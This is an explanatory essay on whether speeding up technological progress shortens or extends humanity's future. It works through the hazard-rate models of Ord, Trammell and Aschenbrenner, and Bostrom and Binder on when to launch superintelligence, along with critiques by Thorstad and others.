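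If humanity could otherwise expect another million years, all about as good as the present, avoiding one year of this risk at 1 in 870,000 would add a little over a year to the expected future. That is about enough to make up for the skipped year. But 1 in 870,000 is an upper bound, and the real risk may be far smaller. Mass extinctions have happened roughly once every 30 million years, and at that rate, avoiding a year of risk would add only about 12 days.

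The reply therefore works only for someone who expects a very long or very valuable future and is confident that the extra speed adds no danger of its own. Even a small increase in human-made risk, equal to the natural risk removed, would cancel the benefit. We can't rule that out from the fossil record, which predates nuclear weapons. President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was more than four times their most cautious upper limit on natural risk. According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), further breakthroughs will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

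### Progress, stasis and the car on the highway

Ord accepts that progress may well be better than stasis, and that if progress is fragile, people should protect it. Giving up all future improvement is a much bigger loss than getting it a year late. In the example, a society that stayed at today's level for the whole century would end up with 100 instead of 150.

Even this comparison depends on what causes the end. Suppose a technology that people will discover in year 100 is certain to kill everyone. A society that stopped advancing in year 99, and then lived for another century at a quality of 1.99, would gain 199 from that century alone. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, mentions in a footnote that people would ideally find the point just before the fatal invention and stay there for a while. But nobody knows where that point is, and a society that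 tried to stand still might decline instead.

Another argument for speed, based on the risk of decline, is that economies growing at a steady 3 to 5 per cent a year are more stable. Ord finds this plausible, but notes that it would favour faster growth in a country growing at 2 per cent and might favour slower growth in one already at 5 per cent. The argument therefore supports a particular range of speeds, and anyone making it still has to weigh the added stability against an earlier end.

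Members of progress studies, a movement that investigates where progress comes from and how to get more of it, have the most at stake in this dispute. They have argued at length with effective altruists who worry about existential risk, though the two groups have much in common. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford start from this common ground, which includes a strong interest in how to steer technological progress.

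*Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, a post on the EA Forum, describes humanity as riding in a car on the highway of progress. Both sides think the trip is good, and that going faster would be better as long as the car doesn't crash. The EA/XR side, which focuses on existential risk, wants a better grip on the wheel before accelerating. The Progress Studies side thinks the car is already slowing down and wants to get it moving again, and it treats better steering as secondary.

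Ord's objection applies to the point both sides agree on. If the highway has a fixed length and the time spent travelling is what matters, a faster car just finishes the trip sooner. Going faster is better only if the trip ends at a set time and the road keeps improving, because a faster car then gets further along it.

### Betting on a distant end

Since nobody knows which kind of end humanity faces, it makes sense to weigh the two by their probabilities. If q is the chance that the end date is fixed, a one-year advancement costs a year at today's value, v0, for certain and gains one at the final value, vT, with probability q. It is worth making when

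q × vT > v0

In the worked example, the final year is only about twice as good as the first, so a fixed end has to be slightly more likely than not for going faster to break even. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, a 10 per cent chance of a fixed end is enough. Ord gives the 10 per cent figure himself and calls this approach a promising way to save the case for progress.

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* similarly argues that people should favour faster progress even if they have no idea whether their civilisation will destroy itself or last until an outside force ends it. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably badly governed, crowded into one place and short-lived, whereas one that lasts until an outside force ends it has probably spread widely and learned to make good decisions. Most of the value therefore lies in futures whose end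 is fixed by an outside force, and in those futures faster progress is better.

The conclusion could be right, but the total value of a future is the wrong thing to compare, because a longer future makes an advancement worth more only if its final year is also better. The essay concedes that people should slow down if self-inflicted ends were 15 times as likely and the other futures only 10 times as valuable. On Ord's formula, at odds of 15 to 1, the final year must be more than 16 times as good as this one. A civilisation spread across thousands of star systems could easily meet that threshold, but an Earth with today's population and somewhat happier people would not. Whether speeding up is a good bet therefore depends on how good life will eventually become and whether a larger population makes the world better.

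The inequality also treats q as given. If going faster makes self-destruction more likely, which the essay acknowledges is possible, even a very good final year may not make up for the added risk.

### How much general speed matters in the long run

Years before Ord's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that the general speed of progress has little effect on the far future, whether that effect is good or bad. He agreed that progress had been hugely beneficial, and thought it should be the main priority for anyone who cares only about the next century, or perhaps the next five centuries. He said he found it painful to argue the other side.

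Christiano argues that progress and improvement have gone together because better technology makes life better at the time and also helps people develop still better technology. That explains the historical pattern well, but it also suggests that the pattern will end when technology stops improving. Growth of 2 per cent a year, continued for 10,000 years, would multiply the economy by about 10^86, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. So growth has to slow almost to nothing at some point, and if humanity survives, most of its future will come after that. People living then will have roughly the same technology whether their ancestors reached the plateau in one century or the next.

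If the world of 1900 had replaced the world of 1800, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but Christiano thought the same events would then have followed a hundred years early. A more advanced society may cope better with threats, but he argued that people create most of the serious ones through technology, so faster progress brings problems forward at almost the same rate as solutions. He concluded that which kinds of progress come first matters far more than the overall speed of progress, and he estimated the difference at about a factor of ten.

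His argument is strongest if nearly all the important dangers come from technology and the order of events stays the same. He acknowledged some evidence that faster growth might make people more generous or institutions more capable, but he considered this speculative. Any such effect would be a change of direction caused by speed. The long record of rising incomes doesn't establish this effect, because it mostly shows that richer people live better, and a society can become just as rich slowly.

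### Galaxies out of reach

The universe is expanding at a rate that doesn't depend on human progress. Because the expansion is accelerating, distant galaxies are continually passing beyond the reach of anything that could leave Earth. If humanity will one day settle other galaxies, starting earlier means it can reach more of them.

Ord (2021) calculated in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a signal travelling at the speed of light could still reach about 20 billion galaxies. Each year of delay puts about three of them permanently out of reach. That is thousands of stars every second, which sounds like a reason to hurry.

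Each year of delay, though, loses only about one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of them, and waiting 100 million years about 2 per cent. Only delays approaching a billion years would lose a large share, around 20 per cent. The proportions are nearly the same for spacecraft much slower than light. They depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and Ord says that this isn't settled.

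If the value of the future is proportional to the resources people can reach, a year's delay is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of surviving to the launch by more than one part in 5 billion. An equally small improvement in spacecraft speed, or in what people do when they arrive, would also justify the delay. Ord (2020) gives the same figure in *The Precipice* as his reason for rejecting what he calls a "grand strategy of haste". Even the modest benefit of escaping natural catastrophe a year sooner, at one extinction per 30 million years, is more than 150 times as large as one part in 5 billion.

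### What past gains can't show

Historians and economists have shown in detail that progress made lives longer, freer and richer. These gains are good evidence that the next few decades of progress will help the people who live through them. But we can learn almost nothing from them about when humanity's future will end, or whether faster progress would bring that end closer. A general case for speed also needs an argument about what will end humanity's future and how the timing depends on progress.

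Ord argues that if advancing everything together would do harm, but some kinds of progress, such as medicine or moral understanding, are plainly good, then advancing only the other kinds would do more harm than advancing everything. He suspects that these other kinds might include much of the scientific, technological and economic progress that enthusiasts most want to speed up.

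## Does moving faster shorten the time spent in danger?

Ord's accounting leaves one argument for speed, which is that a civilisation that skips a year might also avoid that year's danger. For natural disasters, this would lower the chance of existential catastrophe by at most about one in 870,000. Human technology may be far more dangerous. Economists often assume a one-in-a-thousand chance of existential catastrophe each year, a figure taken from Nicholas Stern's work on climate change. If human technology carries that much risk, getting through the dangerous period a year sooner would avoid nearly 900 times as much risk as in the natural case.

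The most developed formal case for speed starts from the idea that moving faster could shorten the time spent in danger. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that accelerating technology across the board usually lowers the chance that humanity ever destroys itself, or leaves it unchanged, even if it makes the next few decades more dangerous. Philip Trammell is an economist. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the first draft as a summer research fellow in 2019, is better known for a 2024 essay predicting human-level AI by the late 2020s.

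### Less time at each level

The hazard rate, written δ, is the chance of existential catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The chance of surviving until time t is

S(t) = exp(−∫δ dt)

where the integral runs from now until t. It measures the area under a graph of the hazard rate, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call cumulative risk. Over an endless future, humanity has a chance of surviving only if that area is finite, so the hazard rate must eventually fall towards zero, and fast enough.

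Suppose humanity must get through 100 dangerous years, with a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year, before reaching safety. Cumulative risk is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.2), or 82 per cent. If people fit the same development into 50 years and the hazard rate stays the same, cumulative risk falls to 0.1 and the chance of survival rises to 90 per cent.

The same reasoning works when the hazard rate varies. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose the hazard rate depends only on A. Trammell and Aschenbrenner then add up the risk by technology level instead of by date:

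cumulative risk = ∫δ(A) dt = ∫δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA = ∫δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Here Ȧ is the speed at which technology passes through level A. Each level's contribution to the total hazard is its hazard rate multiplied by the time civilisation spends there. Moving faster shortens that time without changing the hazard rate at any level, so the total hazard falls.

This remains true even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. People living through an acceleration would face that danger sooner, so their own decades would be riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out in January 2025 conference slides, also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down. This reverses the usual debate, in which the people who care most about the distant future tend to ask for caution.

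If the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough, cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain. A temporary burst of progress can't change that, but a permanent acceleration sometimes can. Suppose the hazard rate is 1/A, where A is the level of technology. If A grows as 1 + t, cumulative risk is infinite. If it grows as (1 + t)², cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37 per cent.

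Even if catastrophe is certain eventually, speed can do harm by bringing it closer. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1 per cent a year now, and in ten years it will jump to 1 per cent and stay there. Humanity can expect to survive about 109 more years. If the rate jumps today instead, humanity can expect only 100. The chance of lasting forever is zero in both cases, but the earlier jump takes away about nine expected years, which is a loss to anyone who values the time before the end.

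For faster progress to reduce risk, the lead also has to last. If technology jumps ahead and then stalls until it is back on the old schedule, people spend extra time at the more advanced level, which adds risk if that level is more dangerous. Even in this simple model, a slowdown that people later make up in full reduces risk while danger is still rising, because it replaces time at a riskier level with time at a safer one.

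The time spent in danger does count against stopping for good, because a hazard rate that stays constant forever, however low, makes catastrophe certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the century's other dangers again, and repeating the century enough times would eventually lead to catastrophe. In *securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner put it more bluntly: "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". But catastrophe can take a long time to become likely. At a hazard rate of one in a thousand per year, the chance of survival takes almost 700 years to fall to 50%.

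### Why the danger might pass

The case for speed depends on the hazard rate eventually falling. Many people who worry about existential risk believe it will, if humanity survives long enough. They say we are living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which people have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to manage it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that this can look naive to anyone who thinks technology has raised the danger so far, but they offer an economic reason to expect the danger to start falling.

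In their policy model, a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

C = A·x

δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1

A is now the most that people could consume, and x is the share they do consume. They give up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous processes or by paying for measures such as pandemic detection. The constant δ̄ sets the scale of the danger. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate, and β measures how strongly a cut in consumption lowers it.

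With α = 1 and β = 2, the values in the paper's simulation, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving x cuts it to a quarter. A society that becomes twice as productive and puts the whole gain into safety keeps its old standard of living and halves its hazard rate. If β were no larger than α, people could not lower the hazard rate this way, and catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to nothing.

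How much safety the planner buys depends on a third number, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At consumption level C, an extra dollar is worth C^(−γ), so if γ is 1.5, doubling everyone's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to about 35 per cent of what it was.

The planner weighs the benefit of higher consumption against the danger it adds. Raising consumption, C, by one per cent brings a benefit proportional to C^(1−γ) and an expected loss proportional to δ × v, where δ is the hazard rate and v is the value of civilisation's future. If γ is above 1, v levels off as people get richer, because each addition to consumption matters less than the one before, while C^(1−γ) shrinks towards zero. The benefit and the loss stay equal only if δ shrinks too, and it does so exponentially, which keeps cumulative risk finite. If γ equals 1, δ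 falls only like 1/t, so cumulative risk is infinite. If γ is below 1, δ settles at some positive level. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is greater than 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner take 1.5 as a central estimate from macroeconomics.

In the early years people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, the planner starts spending on safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution first rises with national income and then declines. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), speed is appealing in this setting because, although faster growth makes each year more dangerous for a while, people spend fewer years in danger before they are rich enough to spend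 on safety.

A planner who expects faster growth also has more to protect, so she becomes more careful before the extra wealth arrives. Slow growth may never provide enough safety, even if it continues forever. With the simulation's parameter values, survival is impossible if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation starts in 1949, when a war between nuclear superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 per cent a year in 2024 and peaks in about 2049. Humanity's chance of surviving from 2024 onwards is about 65 per cent. They then suppose that technology jumps ahead ten years overnight. This removes ten years from the hazard curve, lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011, and raises the chance of survival by 0.7 percentage points. But the jump also raises the chance of catastrophe over the following 15 years from about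 1.7 per cent to 2.1 per cent.

On these figures, advancing everything by a year would raise the chance of survival by about 0.065 percentage points. That is roughly 650 times the one-in-a-million improvement that Ord thought a year's advancement was worth in a future lasting a million years. If the model is right, moving faster improves humanity's odds, and that matters much more than getting good things sooner.

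But the figures are mostly inputs to the model. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the constants so that today's hazard rate would match Stern's number and the curve would turn down after about a century. They show that a turning point can follow from ordinary economic assumptions, but they give no evidence that one is due by the middle of this century.

### When the change itself is dangerous

Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain a black ball, a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it. In the online discussion of the 2019 draft of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader asked whether faster growth just meant drawing the same balls sooner. If so, faster growth would not change the chance of drawing a black one.

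Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the point for some dangers. They distinguish state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous condition lasts, from transition risk, which comes from making a change. A stockpile of nuclear missiles is a state risk, because every year brings another chance of war. An experiment with a new virus is a transition risk. In a comparison from the 2019 discussion, running through falling rain reduces the time spent under it, but if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, a runner would hit as many as a walker.

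Suppose reaching safety takes ten experiments, each with a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.98^10, or 82 per cent, whether they take a century or a decade. But people in a hurry may test less carefully, or start the next experiment before they understand the last. If rushing doubles the risk of each experiment to 4 per cent, the chance of survival falls to 66 per cent.

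| Source of danger | Survival over 100 years | Survival at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|
| State risk of 0.2% a year | 82% | 90% |
| Ten experiments at 2% each | 82% | 82% |
| Ten experiments, if rushing doubles the risk of each | 82% | 66% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner capture all three cases by adding the speed of progress to the hazard rate:

δ = δ̄·A^α·Ȧ^ζ·x^β

With policy held fixed, the risk from passing through each level of technology is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). If ζ is less than 1, going faster lowers cumulative risk. If ζ equals 1, speed makes no difference, as the economist Chad Jones assumes in his models of risky invention and of AI. If ζ is greater than 1, going faster raises cumulative risk. In the last row of the table, doubling the speed doubles the risk of each experiment, so ζ is 2.

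The real world contains both kinds of danger. If humanity faces the yearly risk and the ten experiments together, it has a 67 per cent chance of survival at the original pace. Doubling the pace raises this to 74 per cent if the experiments become no riskier, but lowers it to 60 per cent if their risk doubles. A fairly modest loss of care, raising the risk of each experiment from 2 per cent to just under 3 per cent, is enough to cancel the benefit of halving the time.

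The same example shows that one speed can be safer than both faster and slower ones. Let s be the pace as a multiple of the original, and let the risk of each experiment rise in proportion to it. Cumulative risk is then approximately

0.2/s + 0.2·s

The first term is state risk, which falls as the period shortens, and the second is transition risk. With these invented numbers, the sum is smallest at s = 1, so the original pace is the safest. The safest pace would be twice the original if state risk were four times as large, and half the original if it were a quarter as large.

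The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* centres on this kind of trade-off. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is "typically positive and may easily be high". According to a passage from the new version reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

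This claim is more careful than "faster is safer". It rules out a permanent standstill as the safest policy, but it doesn't establish whether the world is now moving faster or slower than the safest rate. 2PM told executives that risk "is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That follows only if the present pace is too slow. In the invented example, the safest speed is above zero, but reaching it could still mean cutting the current speed in half.

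Transition risk is a weaker argument against speed when a good planner sets safety spending. Faster experimentation gives her a reason to spend more on safety, and once she has begun doing so, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β = 2 and γ = 1.5, that limit is 5 instead of 1. But the calculation assumes safety measures that cover every experiment at once, such as monitoring sewage for new diseases. It doesn't apply to equipment that each laboratory needs separately, since doubling the number of experiments then doubles the equipment needed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer the result only as a sign that policy can change the answer.

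If all the danger were transition risk, stopping would be the safest course, since nobody would develop another new technology that might prove dangerous. In the 2019 discussion, a reader used Ord's estimates to suggest that stopping growth might cut this century's human-made risk from about 19 per cent to between 0.3 and 4 per cent. The reply was that most of Ord's risk comes from developments later in the century, and that the hazard rate then might be only 1 per cent per century, mostly from existing nuclear weapons and an unstable climate. A halt, on this view, might lower it to 0.8 per cent.

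Both sets of numbers are guesses, and they are compatible. At 0.8 per cent a century, people could pause growth for nearly 28 centuries before the total risk reached 20 per cent, so stopping would add danger only very slowly. But they would still face the later dangers when growth resumed, unless they had used the time to make the next steps safer. How long it is worth waiting for that is a separate calculation.

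### When protection has its own timetable

The case for speed also requires everything that affects the danger to speed up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which it doesn't. The hazard rate is

δ = A(t)·x(t), with x(t) = (1 + t)^(−2)

Here x stands for policies and tools that reduce the danger more as time passes, on a schedule that faster technology doesn't affect. Technology grows as (1 + t)^k, and an acceleration raises k from below 1 to above 1.

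With k = 0.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−1.5). The area under that curve is 2, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or 13.5 per cent. With k = 1.5, the hazard rate is (1 + t)^(−0.5), which falls so slowly that the area is infinite, so the acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero.

The chance of survival in the fast world would rise to 75 per cent if protection sped up in step with technology. In the slow world, x equals A^(−4), because A is the square root of 1 + t. If that link between protection and technology held in the fast world, x would fall as (1 + t)^(−6), and cumulative risk would be only about 0.29.

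| Technology | Protective factors | Cumulative risk | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + t)^0.5 | (1 + t)^(−2) | 2 | 13.5% |
| (1 + t)^1.5 | (1 + t)^(−2), on the old schedule | infinite | 0% |
| (1 + t)^1.5 | (1 + t)^(−3), somewhat faster | 2 | 13.5% |
| (1 + t)^1.5 | (1 + t)^(−6), keeping full pace | 0.29 | 75% |

So the same acceleration of technology can either save humanity or destroy it. For humanity to break even, protection has to speed up too, though not by as much as technology does. In the policy model protection always speeds up, because the planner adjusts x the moment technology changes. Governments pass laws and negotiate treaties more slowly than that, and we need evidence from outside the model to know whether safety research and institutions speed up when AI does.

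### Is the time of perils real?

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the danger is temporary. People who think existential risk is high usually blame new technologies with unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning the danger should grow. Anyone who expects it to fall has to explain why people will soon become so much better at managing it.

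Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve probably the best explanation on offer, but he objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version on three grounds.

- It made consumption the source of danger, whereas the most worrying risks, such as engineered pathogens and rogue AI, come from technology.
- It treated safety work as reliably safe. A system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth, and Thorstad notes that some people who worry about existential risk oppose developing such systems for that reason.
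- It assumed that society divides its resources between consumption and safety in the best possible way.

The 2024 model largely answers the first objection, since the hazard rate now depends directly on technology. It doesn't answer the second, because giving up consumption for safety always lowers the hazard rate by assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also reply to scepticism about the time of perils by arguing that if the danger never falls, humanity is doomed whatever it does, so people who care about its long-term survival should act as if the danger will fall. That is a reasonable way to choose what to do, but it gives no reason to believe the danger will fall, and it ignores the years that a doomed civilisation might lose by moving faster.

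Thorstad set aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period. One reader of Harris's *Summary* (2023) of a later version of Thorstad's paper complained in the comments that this possibility was the main reason most people believe in a time of perils. Another, Wei Dai, argued that a civilisation that had invented nearly everything worth inventing could build defences against every known threat without worrying about new ones. Risk would then stay high only if some threat had no affordable defence, a possibility he put at perhaps 20 per cent. Dai's argument for eventual safety is better than the one from the Kuznets curve because it doesn't depend on γ. It would favour hurrying only if hurrying didn't make the remaining inventions more dangerous.

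Representing all of technology with a single number is also a problem, because the hazard rate will depend on which inventions come first, how dangerous each one is, and how well institutions hold up. Nobody has measured α or β, and they could change as new kinds of technology appear. The idea that richer people are willing to pay more for safety is much more secure than any particular curve.

### Doubts about the planner

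Even people who want more safety may not get it. Safety from extinction is a global public good. Everybody benefits from it, so each country would prefer others to pay for it. Thorstad points out that even a country with 5 per cent of the world's population has only a twentieth of the world's incentive to act. Political leaders also face elections long before most of the benefits arrive.

The researcher Carl Shulman raised competition as a further difficulty for the 2020 version. A single planner acting for the whole world would never build nuclear weapons, because she would have no enemies to use them against. Real governments build them because they fear being conquered, and they may feel that fear at any level of income. The nuclear powers have become much richer since 1949 and have kept their arsenals, though these are smaller than at the height of the Cold War.

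Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments spend far too little on reducing existential risk, even by the standards of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite this work but reply that policy need not be perfect. They argue that if governments will eventually weigh safety against consumption reasonably well, growth makes them do so sooner, and slowing down helps only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh that benefit. This reply works if the problem is ordinary neglect, which wealth could plausibly cure, but it is weaker if the problem is an arms race, because richer rivals can also afford more dangerous weapons.

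*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI, where the AI does nothing to reduce existential risk. In one version of the model, the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption, so faster growth makes each year more dangerous. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough (γ above 1), a planner deciding whether to accept such a world will tolerate very little risk, however fast the growth. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same preferences make growth safer, because the planner can spend the proceeds on protection.

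### Applying the result to AI

In January 2025, the newsletter article *AI acceleration*, from Faster, please!, presented Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper as a reason to fear that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner are more guarded, saying that their paper is no argument against regulating dangerous technologies, since much of the benefit of growth comes from bringing stricter regulation sooner. They also write that if Andreessen, whose manifesto they mention, thinks society should never give up much consumption for safety, their work doesn't support him.

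Their conference slides list what someone would have to believe before concluding that faster AI development reduces existential risk:

1. AI will soon carry out or accelerate technological development across the board, so that changing the pace of AI changes the pace of everything.
2. The danger depends mainly on the state of technology, or rises not much faster than in proportion to the speed of development.
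3. Policymakers will strike the best balance between consumption and safety.

They argue that anyone who accepts all three should favour speed, even if reducing existential risk is their only goal. They add that this has no bearing on how strictly governments should regulate the use of AI, or on whether to slow particular kinds of AI development.

The first condition is plausible for research that AI can do on a computer, but much less so for treaties, courts and public understanding, which also affect the danger. The second may not hold in the cases that worry people most, since one of the slides' examples of transition risk is building an AI whose impact is unknown but immediate. No government so far has met the third.

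## How long a delay is extra safety worth?

Suppose most of the danger lies in one step, such as launching the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Waiting gives researchers time to make that step safer, but it also postpones the benefits while other dangers continue. Writers who have quantified this trade-off recommend anything from launching at once to waiting many decades, in large part because they differ on whose lives to count.

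### The cost of an empty universe

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom estimated how many possible lives delay would prevent if humanity will one day settle other stars. Our supercluster of galaxies contains roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time, and every second of delay would prevent more than 10 trillion possible lives. If computers could run human minds as software, the figure would rise to about 10^29 lives a second.

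On these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity. But Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. Raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it on average, enough to justify a delay of up to 10 million years. With Ord's figure, a loss of one part in 5 billion for each year of delay, the limit would be about 50 million years.

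This view is impersonal: it counts people who may or may not come to exist as well as those alive now. The exact numbers hardly matter as long as the future is very long and each extra good life adds value. But the comparison shows only that a delay loses little of the future's value. To be worthwhile, the delay must still make us safer, and something else might destroy civilisation during the wait.

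### When waiting is dangerous too

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, cites a minimal model by Damon Binder that sets the state risk of waiting against the transition risk of launching. Let h be the yearly chance that something other than superintelligence wipes out humanity, and let A(t) be the chance that a launch at time t goes well. A good launch ends all the danger, and a bad one kills everyone. The chance of a good outcome is then

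P(t) = e^(−ht) × A(t)

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. P stops rising when

A′(t) / A(t) = h

In other words, people should wait as long as the chance of a good launch is growing, in proportional terms, faster than h.

Now suppose that safety research reduces the launch risk, p, at a steady proportional rate λ. The chance of a good launch is 1 − p, and it grows by λp a year. Putting this into the rule gives

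λp / (1 − p) = h, so p = h / (h + λ)

With λ at 10 per cent a year, the launch risk worth accepting is about 1 per cent if the background hazard h is 0.1 per cent, and about 9 per cent if h is 1 per cent. Starting from a launch risk of 20 per cent, people would wait about 30 years at the lower hazard and about 8 years at the higher one. Waiting would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80 per cent to 96 per cent at the lower hazard, but only to 84 per cent at the higher one.

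In the model, never launching can be the best choice only if h eventually falls towards zero. If it doesn't, waiting forever makes catastrophe certain, so even a very dangerous launch offers a better chance. Even then, a long delay before launching can still be best.

The right value of h also depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that fears a nuclear attack might put its own yearly risk at 1 per cent, even if the yearly risk of human extinction is only 0.1 per cent. It would then launch AI once the risk from doing so fell to 9 per cent, although humanity would do better to wait until it fell to 1 per cent.

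Publishing safety research can therefore do harm. A new technique that cuts the launch risk from 12 to 6 per cent could prompt that government to launch at once. This would make the world safer if the government would soon have launched at 9 per cent anyway, but would make things worse if other countries would have held it back until the risk reached 1 per cent.

### Counting only people alive today

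A person-affecting view judges outcomes by the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, on this view, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of 6 billion people, a loss he put in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. But he thought people already alive had some chance of surviving to benefit from very advanced technology. If so, they have to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the technology arrives, and speed matters much more.

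Bostrom works through that case in his 2026 paper. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them, including ageing. He therefore rejects the comparison between launching superintelligence and playing Russian roulette, and instead compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

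(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is based on a comparison between launching now and never launching, and it considers only average life expectancy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that calling such a risk "acceptable" based on this model could be highly misleading.

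If research can make the launch safer, never launching is the wrong alternative to compare it with. So Bostrom next asks how long to wait. Let m0 be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, 1/40, and let m1 be the chance after a successful one, 1/1,400. Let r be the rate at which safety research reduces the launch risk. A person who waits slightly longer gets that extra time and a safer launch, but might die before it happens. The gains and losses balance when the launch risk is

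p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

This is almost Binder's formula, but it uses a person's own chance of dying instead of the chance of human extinction. If safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, the average person should accept a launch risk of about 19 per cent. Someone who wants to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and puts the background hazard at 0.1 per cent a year, should wait until the risk falls to about 1 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the first wait is eight months and the second is roughly 30 years.

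In the model, the best delay is longest when safety research reduces risk at a moderate rate. If the starting risk is 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years when research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, but only 1.7 years when it cuts the risk by 90 per cent a year, because the work is soon done. When research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the best option in the model is to launch immediately, because too many people would die while waiting for a small improvement.

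### Discounting, quality and caution

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. He discounts future years of life by 3 per cent a year, then assumes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and finally assumes that each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many. The table shows how the results for four cases change at each step.

| Starting risk, and yearly cut in risk | Basic model | With discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
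|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, cut by 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50%, cut by 1% a year | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 50%, cut by 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80%, cut by 10% a year | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting the future favors a longer wait, because most of the benefit is centuries away while the risk of dying at launch is near. If life would be better after the launch, that is a reason to wait less, because each year of delay is spent in worse conditions. If the improvement is large enough, discounting also becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life soon.

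The last column accounts for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which implies that doubling a lifespan makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. The adjustment slightly lengthens most of the delays.

The recommendation in the second row changes from launching now to waiting 29 years and back again. Discounting lowers the risk worth accepting in that case from 69 to 37 per cent, and risk that falls by 1 per cent a year takes 29 years to drop from 50 to 37 per cent. When safety research is slow, a modest disagreement about values can therefore change the recommended launch date by decades. The recommendations in the third and fourth rows vary less, but they still accept large risks. In the final version of the model,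 the launch in the third row goes ahead at a risk of about 21 per cent.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, people can launch whenever they like and safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom also studies a model with two phases. Phase 1 lasts until artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is ready to deploy. (He draws no sharp line between AGI and superintelligence.) Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment.

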